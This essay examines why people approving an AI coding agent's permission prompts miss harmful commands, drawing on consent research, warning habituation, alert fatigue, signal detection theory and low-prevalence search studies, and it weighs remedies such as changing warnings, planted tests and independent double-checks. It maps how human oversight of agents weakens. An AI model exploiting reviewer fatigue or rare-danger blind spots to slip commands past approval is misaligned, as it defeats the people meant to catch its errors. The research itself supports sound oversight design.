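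Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), ask less of the patient. They treat consent as a waiver. Cutting someone open is normally an assault, and a patient who consents to surgery waives their protection against it for a particular surgeon and operation. The patient needs to know which protections they are giving up, but not everything about the procedure. Manson and O'Neill think fully specific consent is an unattainable ideal. They put more emphasis on the professional's duty to speak honestly and intelligibly and to let the patient ask for more information or change their mind.

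They also point out that people consent to an action as it is described to them. Someone who agrees to "a blood test" hasn't agreed to an HIV test, even if the laboratory runs both on the same sample. By the same reasoning, a programmer who approves "Run the test suite" hasn't obviously approved everything the script does.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure, the legal requirement to give people information so that they can choose well, fails almost everywhere. Many people don't want to make all these decisions or can't follow the text, and the documents are too long and too numerous. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure requirements because disclosure looks cheap and offends almost nobody, but it can take the place of rules that would protect people better.

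One reply to the critics, made by the legal scholar Richard Craswell in 2013, is that disclosure can also work by pushing sellers to improve what they offer, so counting how many consumers understood it can't settle whether it failed. Publishing a privacy policy can also bind a company even if no customer reads it. As McDonald and Cranor describe, American companies generally didn't have to post one, but once they did, the Federal Trade Commission could hold them to it.

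Another reply is to disclose much less. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes dropping the duty to read and instead finding out what consumers already expect. Sellers could enforce an unexpected, unfavourable term only if they put it in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first. They would have to leave terms that meet expectations out of the box. This would save attention for the surprises, but it depends on somebody knowing in advance what would surprise people.

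Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem right about documents like the NameDrop terms. Their case is weaker in medicine, where a rewritten consent form raised comprehension scores by 14 percentage points, although a fifth of the answers were still wrong.

### Where the comparison with AI oversight fails

Consent mainly protects the person who signs, and people may take risks with their own interests. A patient who tells the surgeon to spare them the details may still consent validly, at least on the waiver account. A programmer who approves an agent's command is often protecting other people, such as the customers whose records are in the database. The programmer has no right to waive their protection, and pressing Yes without reading doesn't protect them. But one approval can serve both purposes. Someone who lets an agent reorganise their own holiday photos is partly consenting to a risk and partly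 checking for mistakes, and a careless Yes may be enough for consent.

Reading can also be more worthwhile for someone approving an agent's commands than for someone accepting a software licence. Refusing a licence means going without the software, whereas refusing a command usually means a short delay. Suppose again that 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful. If each harmful request would do $20,000 of damage, the expected loss is $40 a request. A minute spent reading costs perhaps $1, so reading pays for itself even if it catches only one harmful request in ten. If the damage were only $100, reading wouldn't be worth the time even if it caught every harmful request. The argument for not reading licences therefore doesn't apply to an overseer whose agent can affect something valuable. But if customers bear the damage and the programmer spends the time reading, the programmer has a reason to read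 too little.

Careful users can't do much to protect others either. The informed minority was supposed to protect other buyers because everyone got the same contract, but each approval covers only one agent's action. If a programmer refuses to let an agent delete a shared folder, another user's agent can still delete one, unless the developer hears about the refusal and changes the product.

Designers' motives differ too. A company that earns money from tracking wants visitors to its website to accept. Obar argues that service providers share the blame for unread policies because they design sign-up screens that let people agree without opening them. An agent's developer has mixed motives. The developer wants users to refuse a command that would wipe a database, because that would be bad for business, but also wants the agent to seem quick and may be glad of a record showing that the user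 approved. The banner experiments still show how much a design can influence people's answers, but they're a poor guide to which answer an agent's developer will favor.

People who sign consent forms and contracts also have protections that work even if they understood nothing. A review board examines a clinical trial and its consent form before any patient sees them, and a court can strike out an outrageous clause after a buyer has signed. A sandbox similarly limits the harm an AI agent can do, but once a command reaches outside it, the person answering the prompt may be the last check. It is bad when half the participants in a clinical trial fail to understand a point, but the same failure could do more damage in oversight, where the whole purpose of asking is to catch errors.

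### Which findings still apply to permission prompts

These reading rates don't apply to permission prompts. A prompt is short and hard to miss, and a programmer knows more about commands than most patients know about trial design. The licence study therefore doesn't show that one programmer in 1,000 reads prompts.

The gap between feeling informed and being informed is more likely to apply to AI oversight. Patients in Argentina and healthy Americans reading a form online both showed it, and it doesn't depend on whose interests the signature protects. If a company asks its overseers whether they understand what they approve, they will probably say yes. The company would learn more by asking them what a particular command would have changed.

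AI overseers' understanding is likely to be uneven too. Trial participants usually knew that they could leave, but often didn't know the risks. Similarly, an overseer may know how to refuse a request but not which ones to refuse. Training that covers only the controls wouldn't teach them this. A separate problem is that reading each request carefully wouldn't be enough to show their combined effect.

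The consent-form trial also suggests that shortening a request doesn't always make it clearer. Cutting the form from 21 pages to 14 improved understanding, but cutting it to 3 lost most of that benefit. A one-line description of a command is even shorter and may leave out the fact that matters, such as whether the folder has a backup. Consent studies can't establish how long a prompt should be, but they do suggest testing different lengths by what people can answer afterwards. Measuring satisfaction would have been misleading in this trial, because people with the shortest form felt as well informed as people with the best one.

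Teach-back would be easy to adapt to AI approvals. Before a deletion runs, the software could ask the user to type which files will disappear, and hold the command if the answer is wrong. Users couldn't pass that test by clicking out of habit. But if each question took 30 seconds, a developer with 100 prompts a day would spend 50 minutes answering them. The method could therefore cover only a small share of requests, and someone would have to choose which.

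## How repeated prompts lose attention

A person can understand every permission prompt and still stop noticing what is in them. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue." People stop reading prompts for several reasons, not just the tiredness that "fatigue" suggests, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The best-studied reason is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes how this happens with on-screen warnings. When someone first sees a warning, their brain forms a rough model of it and automatically compares similar warnings with that model later. If they match, the brain responds less and relies on the model, so the person may miss a line that has changed. After a day without the warning, the model fades a little and the response partly recovers.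 A warning that looks different also gets more attention because it no longer matches the model.

Habituation to one thing can spread to others that look like it. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to software, where routine notifications often resemble security warnings. Someone who dismisses dozens of harmless notifications may pay less attention to a security warning they have never seen. Permission prompts seem especially prone to this, since an agent may use the same kind of box to ask about running tests and about deleting a branch.

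### Tiredness, habit and choice

Unlike tiredness, which weakens a person's response to everything, habituation weakens their response to what they have seen before. Experimenters can tell the two apart by showing something new late in a session. If attention recovers, tiredness wasn't the main problem.

Habituation concerns attention and is distinct from habit, which concerns actions. In an appendix, Vance and colleagues define a habit as a learned sequence of acts that has become automatic because it gets people what they want. For example, a programmer learns to press Yes automatically because the work then resumes. Habituation needs no reward or action. The two are hard to separate in practice. In a 2007 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón randomly switched the positions of a warning's buttons, and people ignored the warning less often in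 risky situations. The experimenters credited reduced habituation, but moving the buttons would also have disrupted a habit of clicking in one spot.

A person may also make a reasoned decision to stop reading the prompts, as shoppers seem to do with software licences. Making the prompts brighter wouldn't change that decision, but showing fewer pointless ones might.

### What brain scans and eye tracking found

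Most early studies inferred habituation from people ignoring warnings. A group at Brigham Young University measured it directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Anderson, Vance and colleagues reported in 2014 that activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell sharply as people saw warnings repeatedly. It also fell for images of ordinary software, but less sharply. They concluded that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works, not of laziness or carelessness. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a dramatic drop by the second time people saw a warning.

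In the 2018 study, 15 young adults lay in a scanner for about half an hour on each day of a five-day working week while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 260 images a day for three seconds each, and rated how severe each warning was. Twenty warnings looked the same every time and appeared four times a day. Another 20 appeared just as often but looked different each time, with changes such as a red background or a jiggling motion. Each day also included 20 new images of ordinary software, so that the researchers could separate habituation from tiredness.

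Brain activity fell with repeated warnings, both within a session and across the week. The average number of fixations (points where the gaze rests) fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. Within a day, each repeat of an unchanging warning reduced the number of fixations by about 0.31, compared with 0.20 for a changing one.

Attention partly recovered overnight. On average, fixations on a warning fell by roughly 0.76 between its first and fourth showing in a day and rose by 0.37 by the next session, so people started most days a little less attentive than the day before. Changing a warning's appearance didn't improve this recovery.

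The study had only fifteen participants, and people don't normally see 260 warnings and software images in half an hour. Someone who recognises a warning at a glance may still respond to it correctly, so fewer fixations don't necessarily mean worse decisions.

### Three weeks of risky apps

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment to see whether behaviour changed too. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to install and rate three apps each weekday. The researchers had secretly built the app store, which listed each app's permissions before installation. They told the students to refuse any app whose permissions included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time or selling their browsing data. The students first had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that they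 could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. The students saw only about five warnings a day, or 71 each over the study, so a few prompts a day were enough to produce a large fall. They still knew which permissions were dangerous. In the closing survey, they rated their concern at an average of 6 out of 7 for the forbidden permissions and 2 for the harmless ones.

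Habituation may not be the whole explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have decided that the warnings were false alarms. But this was true in both groups, and refusals fell by only 11 percentage points in the group with changing warnings, compared with 32 in the other. That difference is hard to explain unless attention played a large part. Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a break of a day or more, as habituation predicts, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The study didn't test the separate difficulty of spotting something rare, because more than a third of the warnings were for risky apps.

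### Screens that many people never noticed

Habituation doesn't explain every ignored warning. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that Android phones then showed before installing an app. It listed every permission the app requested, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In an online survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. In a separate study, the researchers watched 24 users install an app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know that the screen listed any.

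Three of the ten participants who knew about the permissions volunteered that they used to read them but had stopped. Another participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that asked for her location, because so many did. Habituation could explain these cases, but it can't easily explain why other people had never noticed the permissions. Two of those people mistook the permissions page for legal terms, so they may have treated it like the consent dialogs that resembled licence agreements.

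Many users also misunderstood the permissions. Felt and colleagues asked 302 of the survey respondents what three randomly chosen permissions allowed, and only eight people (3%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though 53% of the answers included at least one correct option. Even people who said they had looked at permissions got only 30% of the questions right, compared with 19% for everyone else. So if more people had looked, most of them would still have been unsure what they were accepting.

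### Browser warnings that people heeded

How often people click through browser security warnings varies with the type of warning and the browser. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested the common belief among security experts that users ignore warnings almost regardless of what they are about. It covered 25.4 million warnings shown during normal browsing in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through 7% of Firefox's warnings about sites with malicious software and 9% of its warnings about phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords. In Chrome, the figures were 23% and 18%. Users clicked through 33% of Firefox's SSL warnings and 70% of Chrome's, which appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity.

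Accuracy probably explains part of the difference between the kinds of warning. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas a harmless site with a badly configured server could trigger an SSL warning. The frequency of warnings may explain part of the difference between the browsers. By default, Firefox stopped warning users about a site once they had accepted it, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who left one suspicious site and visited a trusted one nine times would click through 90% of their warnings in Chrome and 50% in Firefox, even if they read equally carefully in both. Akhawe and Felt also suspect that the extra warnings made Chrome users pay less attention to each one.

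Chrome's three most common SSL warnings give some support to that suspicion.

| Problem with the site's certificate | Share of Chrome's SSL warnings | Users clicked through | About half the clicks came within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The browser doesn't trust the issuer | 56% | 82% | 1.7 seconds |
| The name doesn't match the site | 25% | 63% | 2.2 seconds |
| The certificate has expired | 18% | 57% | 2.7 seconds |

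Users clicked through the most common warning most often and fastest, which is consistent with habituation. But nobody randomised how often each warning appeared, so the pattern may have another cause. Akhawe and Felt suggest that expired-certificate warnings may surprise people into stopping, because they often appear on sites that used to work.

Technical skill didn't seem to make people more careful. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt treated Linux use as a rough sign of skill without testing that assumption. They suggest skilled users may be more willing to take risks, which is a reason to doubt that programmers will read an agent's prompts more carefully than other people.

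### Alerts in the clinic

Medical software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them about vaccines and tests. Studies have found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared two explanations for the overrides. One is cognitive overload, where clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The other is desensitization, which is similar to habituation. An alert works best when it is new, and people gradually stop responding to it.

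A study covered about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. Clinicians with more patients or more appointments accepted reminders about as often as the others. But each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the clinician had already received it about the same patient that year.

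Ancker and colleagues found no general decline in response to new reminders, which counts against desensitization, though they could test only six. Responses to one, for flu vaccines, did fall from an early peak, but many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. In an earlier trial they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

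Clinicians may dismiss repeated reminders because they sensibly stand by their first decision. A doctor who has already judged that a patient doesn't need a test has good reason to dismiss the same reminder a month later. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats. The study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in ways it didn't measure, such as time pressure.

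Alerts can also arrive at a bad moment. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and getting an alert about something else. A coding agent's prompts similarly arrive while the user is thinking about the task. Staff may get rid of alerts that become too burdensome. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, some nursing teams disabled or avoided alarms after earlier experience of unsustainable fatigue. Some OpenAI staff likewise wrote rules broad enough to stop most prompts.

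### Warnings that keep changing

In the app experiment, changing the warning's appearance prevented about two thirds of the fall in refusals, and the benefit was still there after three weeks. Students still habituated to the changing warnings, but more slowly. A developer might see 71 prompts in a day, and the results don't show how long the benefit would last at that rate, because the students had a night's rest after every five or so warnings.

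The experiment also didn't require much judgment. Students were looking for four permissions they knew were forbidden, whereas someone supervising an agent has to work out whether an unfamiliar command is dangerous. The analysis covered only the risky apps, so the higher refusal rate could partly reflect students being warier of every app. They couldn't refuse everything, though, because they had to install three apps a day.

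A prompt could instead change its appearance according to how dangerous the command is, with a plain box for running tests and a red one for deleting files. This would give the user information as well as novelty. But something has to classify the command first, and if a dangerous command is mistakenly shown in a plain box, the user might give it less attention than if every box looked the same.

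### Forcing people to look, or to wait

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested what they called attractors, which draw or force the user's attention to the most important text in a dialog. Some were purely visual, while others temporarily blocked a potentially dangerous choice. To test attractors under heavy repetition, the researchers had participants respond to the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed the text in one field. Only 14% of participants recognised the change immediately, according to Vance and colleagues' summary.

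A 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, *Harder to Ignore?*, varied how often people saw the pop-up. More frequent exposure cut the share who immediately recognised the change to about a third of what it had been. This is more direct evidence about repetition than the cookie experiment, because participants had a change to notice. But both pop-up studies gave online workers an artificial task, so they had less reason to care about the text than someone whose own files are at stake.

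Attractors can help with inattention, but they don't supply missing knowledge. For an AI agent, an attractor might make the user click on the name of the folder that a command will delete. The user would then probably notice if the folder was different from the last one, but still might not know whether anyone needed the files in it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic points of friction" to keep overseers engaged. A simple example is to keep the Yes button inactive for a few seconds. With 100 prompts a day, a three-second delay would take only five minutes in total. It would stop people from approving by reflex, but they could still wait without reading. In the scanner experiment, every warning stayed on the screen for three seconds and participants had to rate it, but they still looked at fewer points as the days went on.

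Extra clicks may not make people reconsider either. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, but users bypassed Chrome's more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as needed, though they hadn't designed their study to test this. Extra clicks did change many answers on cookie banners, perhaps because people care less about cookies than about reaching the site.

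### Repeated approvals from agent users

Most of this evidence predates AI agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Practitioners said their decisions about permission requests depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task and how familiar they were with the agent. But habituation happens without awareness, so people can't reliably report it. Measuring it in agent users would take something like eye tracking, or a test in which one line of a familiar prompt changes.

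Salerno and colleagues also advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If an agent's software offered to create a standing rule after 20 approvals of the same kind of command, approvals given without much attention could become a lasting permission.

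## Why rare dangers are missed

Risky apps were common in the three-week app experiment, but a person supervising an AI agent may answer hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one arrives. People are more likely to miss a danger when it is rare, even if they understand the prompts and are still reading them. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in radar operators, radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

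Researchers often analyse missed dangers with signal detection theory, which separates two possible causes. A person's *sensitivity* is how well they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their *threshold* is how much evidence of harm they need before they refuse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check other models' work, uses the theory because a change in either can alter an overseer's accuracy, and the remedies differ. Better sensitivity lets an overseer catch more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. If an overseer only lowers their threshold, they will catch more harmful requests but also refuse more harmless ones.

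### The best threshold for refusing

Suppose an agent asks to delete an unfamiliar folder, and such commands are ten times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The command then has a *likelihood ratio* of 10. Someone who wants to keep expected losses as low as possible should refuse a request when

likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*)/*p* × *C*/*B*

where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *C* is the cost of refusing a harmless request, and *B* is the damage that refusing a harmful one prevents. Before the person reads the request, the odds that it is harmful are *p* to 1 − *p*. Reading it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. Refusing is worthwhile if the new odds times *B* exceed *C*, and rearranging that condition gives the formula.

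If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 999. The odds that the folder deletion is harmful are then only about 1 to 100, even though it looks suspicious. Refusing it makes sense only if a harmful deletion would be at least about 100 times as bad as a needless refusal.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary reviewer for whom the damage is 100 times that cost. It assumes that the reviewer's impressions of danger follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless requests and one for harmful requests, with the harmful average two standard deviations higher.

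| Harmful requests | Likelihood ratio needed to refuse | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 99% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.99 | 44% | 1.6% |

The reviewer is equally careful and skilled in every row. In the last row, they miss more than half of the harmful requests because catching more would add needless refusals that do more harm than the extra catches would prevent.

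Higher stakes push the threshold for refusal back down. If a harmful action did 20,000 times as much damage as a needless refusal, the same reviewer should catch 99% of harmful requests even when only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. But they would also refuse 69% of harmless requests, or about 138 of every 200 prompts, and few people would keep using an agent that was blocked that often. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better sensitivity, which might come from a clearer prompt or from stopping to investigate a doubtful command.

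People don't calculate any of this. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), how overseers interpret warning signs depends partly on their prior beliefs and on the downsides they expect from errors and interventions. These are rough estimates of *p*, *B* and *C*, and a person can get all three wrong.

### What an approval rate can't reveal

Suppose a developer answers 200 approval prompts a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. In a five-day week they see 1,000 prompts, one of them harmful on average. If they approve 97%, the rate Anthropic reports for its users, they refuse 30. Those 30 could include the harmful prompt or consist entirely of harmless commands the developer disliked for other reasons, so the detection rate could be 100% or zero. Refusing every harmful prompt instead of none changes the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points, which differences in how fussy developers are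 about code would easily hide.

Even approving every prompt proves little over a short period. At this rate of harmful requests, about 82% of days contain none, and on those days a flawless reviewer might approve all 200 prompts. Approval rates alone therefore can't prove or disprove rubber-stamping, and it is an overreach for critics to cite the 97% as proof of carelessness or for a company to cite the other 3% as proof of control.

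A detection rate is much more informative, but *Beyond detection rate* explains that it can't distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in the threshold. If overseers catch 80% of harmful requests after training, up from 60%, they may have become better at recognizing harmful requests or just more suspicious.

### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that its radar operators became less efficient as a shift went on. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes the test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth used to study the problem in 1948. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in short, equal jumps, and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. After about half an hour they got worse at detecting the double jumps, a decline psychologists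 call the vigilance decrement.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on how people's ability to detect signals declines during a long watch. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling a company's overseers to concentrate harder is therefore unlikely to help much.

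Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers miss rare dangers because they lose sensitivity or because they raise their threshold. A 1995 meta-analysis found a loss of sensitivity in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered. Critics later replied that people in these tests raise so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall, so a stricter threshold can look like a loss of sensitivity. They tested this by asking people to watch for the names of four-legged animals and including the names of some other animals as lures. When they compared responses to the targets and the lures, the threshold had risen but sensitivity hadn't fallen. Klein and Feltmate think sensitivity losses shouldn't be dismissed everywhere. They add that some apparent losses come from lapses, when the watcher has stopped paying attention for a while.

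The clock test is a poor model of a permission prompt in one respect, because a double jump is over in a moment and a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view. The vigilance decrement is therefore a greater worry for someone who watches an agent's output scroll past and can only interrupt it than for someone who answers prompts.

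### Targets that seldom appear

People also miss rare things when they can look for as long as they like. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images that somewhat resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, a pattern known as the prevalence effect.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff replicated the finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and offered a hopeful explanation. Many of the misses seem to have been slips, in which people noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among other objects in 1,400 images. Half of them answered only yes or no, and they missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, 19% when one in ten did and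 31% when one in fifty did. The others could also press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10% respectively.

That suggests a simple fix for agents. The software could hold an approved command for a few seconds so the user can withdraw approval. But the study had only ten people in each group, and Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still missed many rare targets in a harder search resembling baggage screening, even with a key to correct their answers.

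Hasty key presses are also unlikely to explain why radiologists miss cancers, since they typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary screening, where about 0.3% of patients had the disease. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

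Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. They point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have reduced the effect they found. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe suggests that perhaps half of the errors in breast screening come from low prevalence.

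*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete summary, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a very large standardised effect of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't differ detectably. The true effect is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a pattern that can arise when journals favour striking results. The researchers couldn't get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

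Most of those experiments put a target in 2% to 5% of images, so they did not test rates as low as 1 in 1,000. A baggage-screening game provides some evidence about rates that low. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

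The threshold may not be the whole cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches and attributed most of the missed rare targets to this. If they are right, inattention caused some of the misses that earlier researchers attributed to caution.

It is also uncertain how well these findings carry over from finding an object in a picture to judging a line of text. Caruso and colleagues note that rarity can have the opposite effect when people classify items one at a time and never learn whether they were right. They begin to count milder cases as targets. With feedback, they become stricter about what they count. When an agent carries on smoothly after each Yes, its user gets a kind of feedback that the approval was fine, so the stricter threshold seems more likely for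 permission prompts, though this is an inference.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

Someone may check an agent less because it has earned their trust. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor a reliable automated system too little to catch its occasional failures. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. A programmer who answers an agent's prompts while writing something else has tasks competing for their attention in this way.

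Much of that evidence comes from simulated control tasks in laboratories. Checking a reliable system less often isn't always a mistake, so researchers need a standard for how much checking is right before they can call it complacency.

Mitchell and colleagues connect the problem to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when something goes wrong. Better agents could therefore make their overseers worse at catching harmful requests, though the overall result may still be an improvement. Suppose a developer cuts an agent's harmful requests from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The imaginary reviewer in the earlier table would then catch 44% of them, down from 84%. In 100,000 requests, the number of harmful actions that got through would fall from about 157 to 56, a drop of 64%.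 If detection had held steady, the drop would have been 90%.

### Planting false threats

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, software that adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the last experiment, 81 students searched 150 displays for either of two letters, with and without 50 planted targets mixed in. Planting targets raised detection of real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

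That is a modest gain for making a quarter of the work fake, and the real targets weren't very rare, appearing in a fifth of the ordinary displays. In another of the experiments, people got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggested this was because planting one letter drew people's gaze towards shapes that resembled it. If the same holds for commands, planting dangerous deletions might help a programmer catch deletions but not an upload of an access token.

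There is little evidence from professional settings. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the projection system detected more threats than airports without it, but the performance data are classified. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not lead to higher sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

Planted tests are more clearly useful for measuring detection rates. The developer in the earlier example would meet about 50 genuinely harmful requests a year, and nobody would know which ones. If the company planted 20 harmful requests a month, it would at least know that the developer should have refused those. A 2026 study of 1,053 people supervising an agent used a planted command to measure detection.

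Planting harmful requests among real ones gives a company only a rough estimate of how many a reviewer catches. Someone who catches 14 of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 46% to 88%, so a month of tests can't rank two decent reviewers. It can expose someone who isn't checking at all, because even a reviewer who catches one harmful request in five would miss all 20 only about 1% of the time. The score also depends on what the company plants, since crude dangers are easier to catch than plausible ones. The software must also block each planted command, even if the reviewer approves it.

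Mitchell and colleagues warn that measurements like these are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance.

### Telling people how they did

Feedback helped Mackworth's clock watchers, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer made the prevalence effect larger. Almost all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn that targets are rare. If an agent displayed "no problem detected" after every approved command, its user might likewise learn that problems are rare.

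Feedback that concentrates on misses works differently. In a mammogram experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to see cancer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also found a benefit from false feedback. An employer could hardly keep lying to its overseers about their mistakes, and overseers who believed the lies would refuse more harmless requests. Honest feedback would list the planted tests an overseer missed and any real harm discovered later.

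Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried something similar in 2007. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises their seven attempts to improve detection. The only one that helped was to place short bursts of frequent targets, with full feedback, among long stretches of rare targets without feedback, and it also raised false alarms. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, although Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a delay did reduce the shift in threshold. Reviewers could easily practise on harmful commands for a few minutes before starting work, but the effect may not last all day.

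### A second pair of eyes

Suppose two people review each request and either can block it. If each catches 70% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 9%. But this takes twice the staff time and leads to more needless refusals. If each refuses 3% of harmless requests, the pair will refuse almost 6%.

The calculation doesn't hold if both people miss the same things or if each relies on the other to do the work. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Searching in pairs was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe's 2007 experiments, but Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second reader reduced the prevalence effect.

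Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found too little good evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. A 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues, based on direct observation of nurses giving medicines to children, found no significant association between mandatory double-checking and fewer errors. In nearly all of the checks, one nurse told the other what to expect, so the second nurse was mostly confirming an answer rather than checking independently. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check without being required to, perhaps because they took more care over checks they thought necessary, but the study was observational and can't establish the cause.

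When two people approve an agent's commands, the second should therefore answer before learning what the first decided. Software can easily enforce this, but the agent would have to wait for both people.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

The same principle can apply between a person and a machine. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In one design, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

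Two papers help explain why the order matters. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that once people see a recommendation, they mix up judging the recommendation with judging the task, and an apparent match changes how much evidence they think is enough. Overall performance can look the same while the pattern of errors changes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements from a person and an AI was more accurate than using the AI as an adviser.

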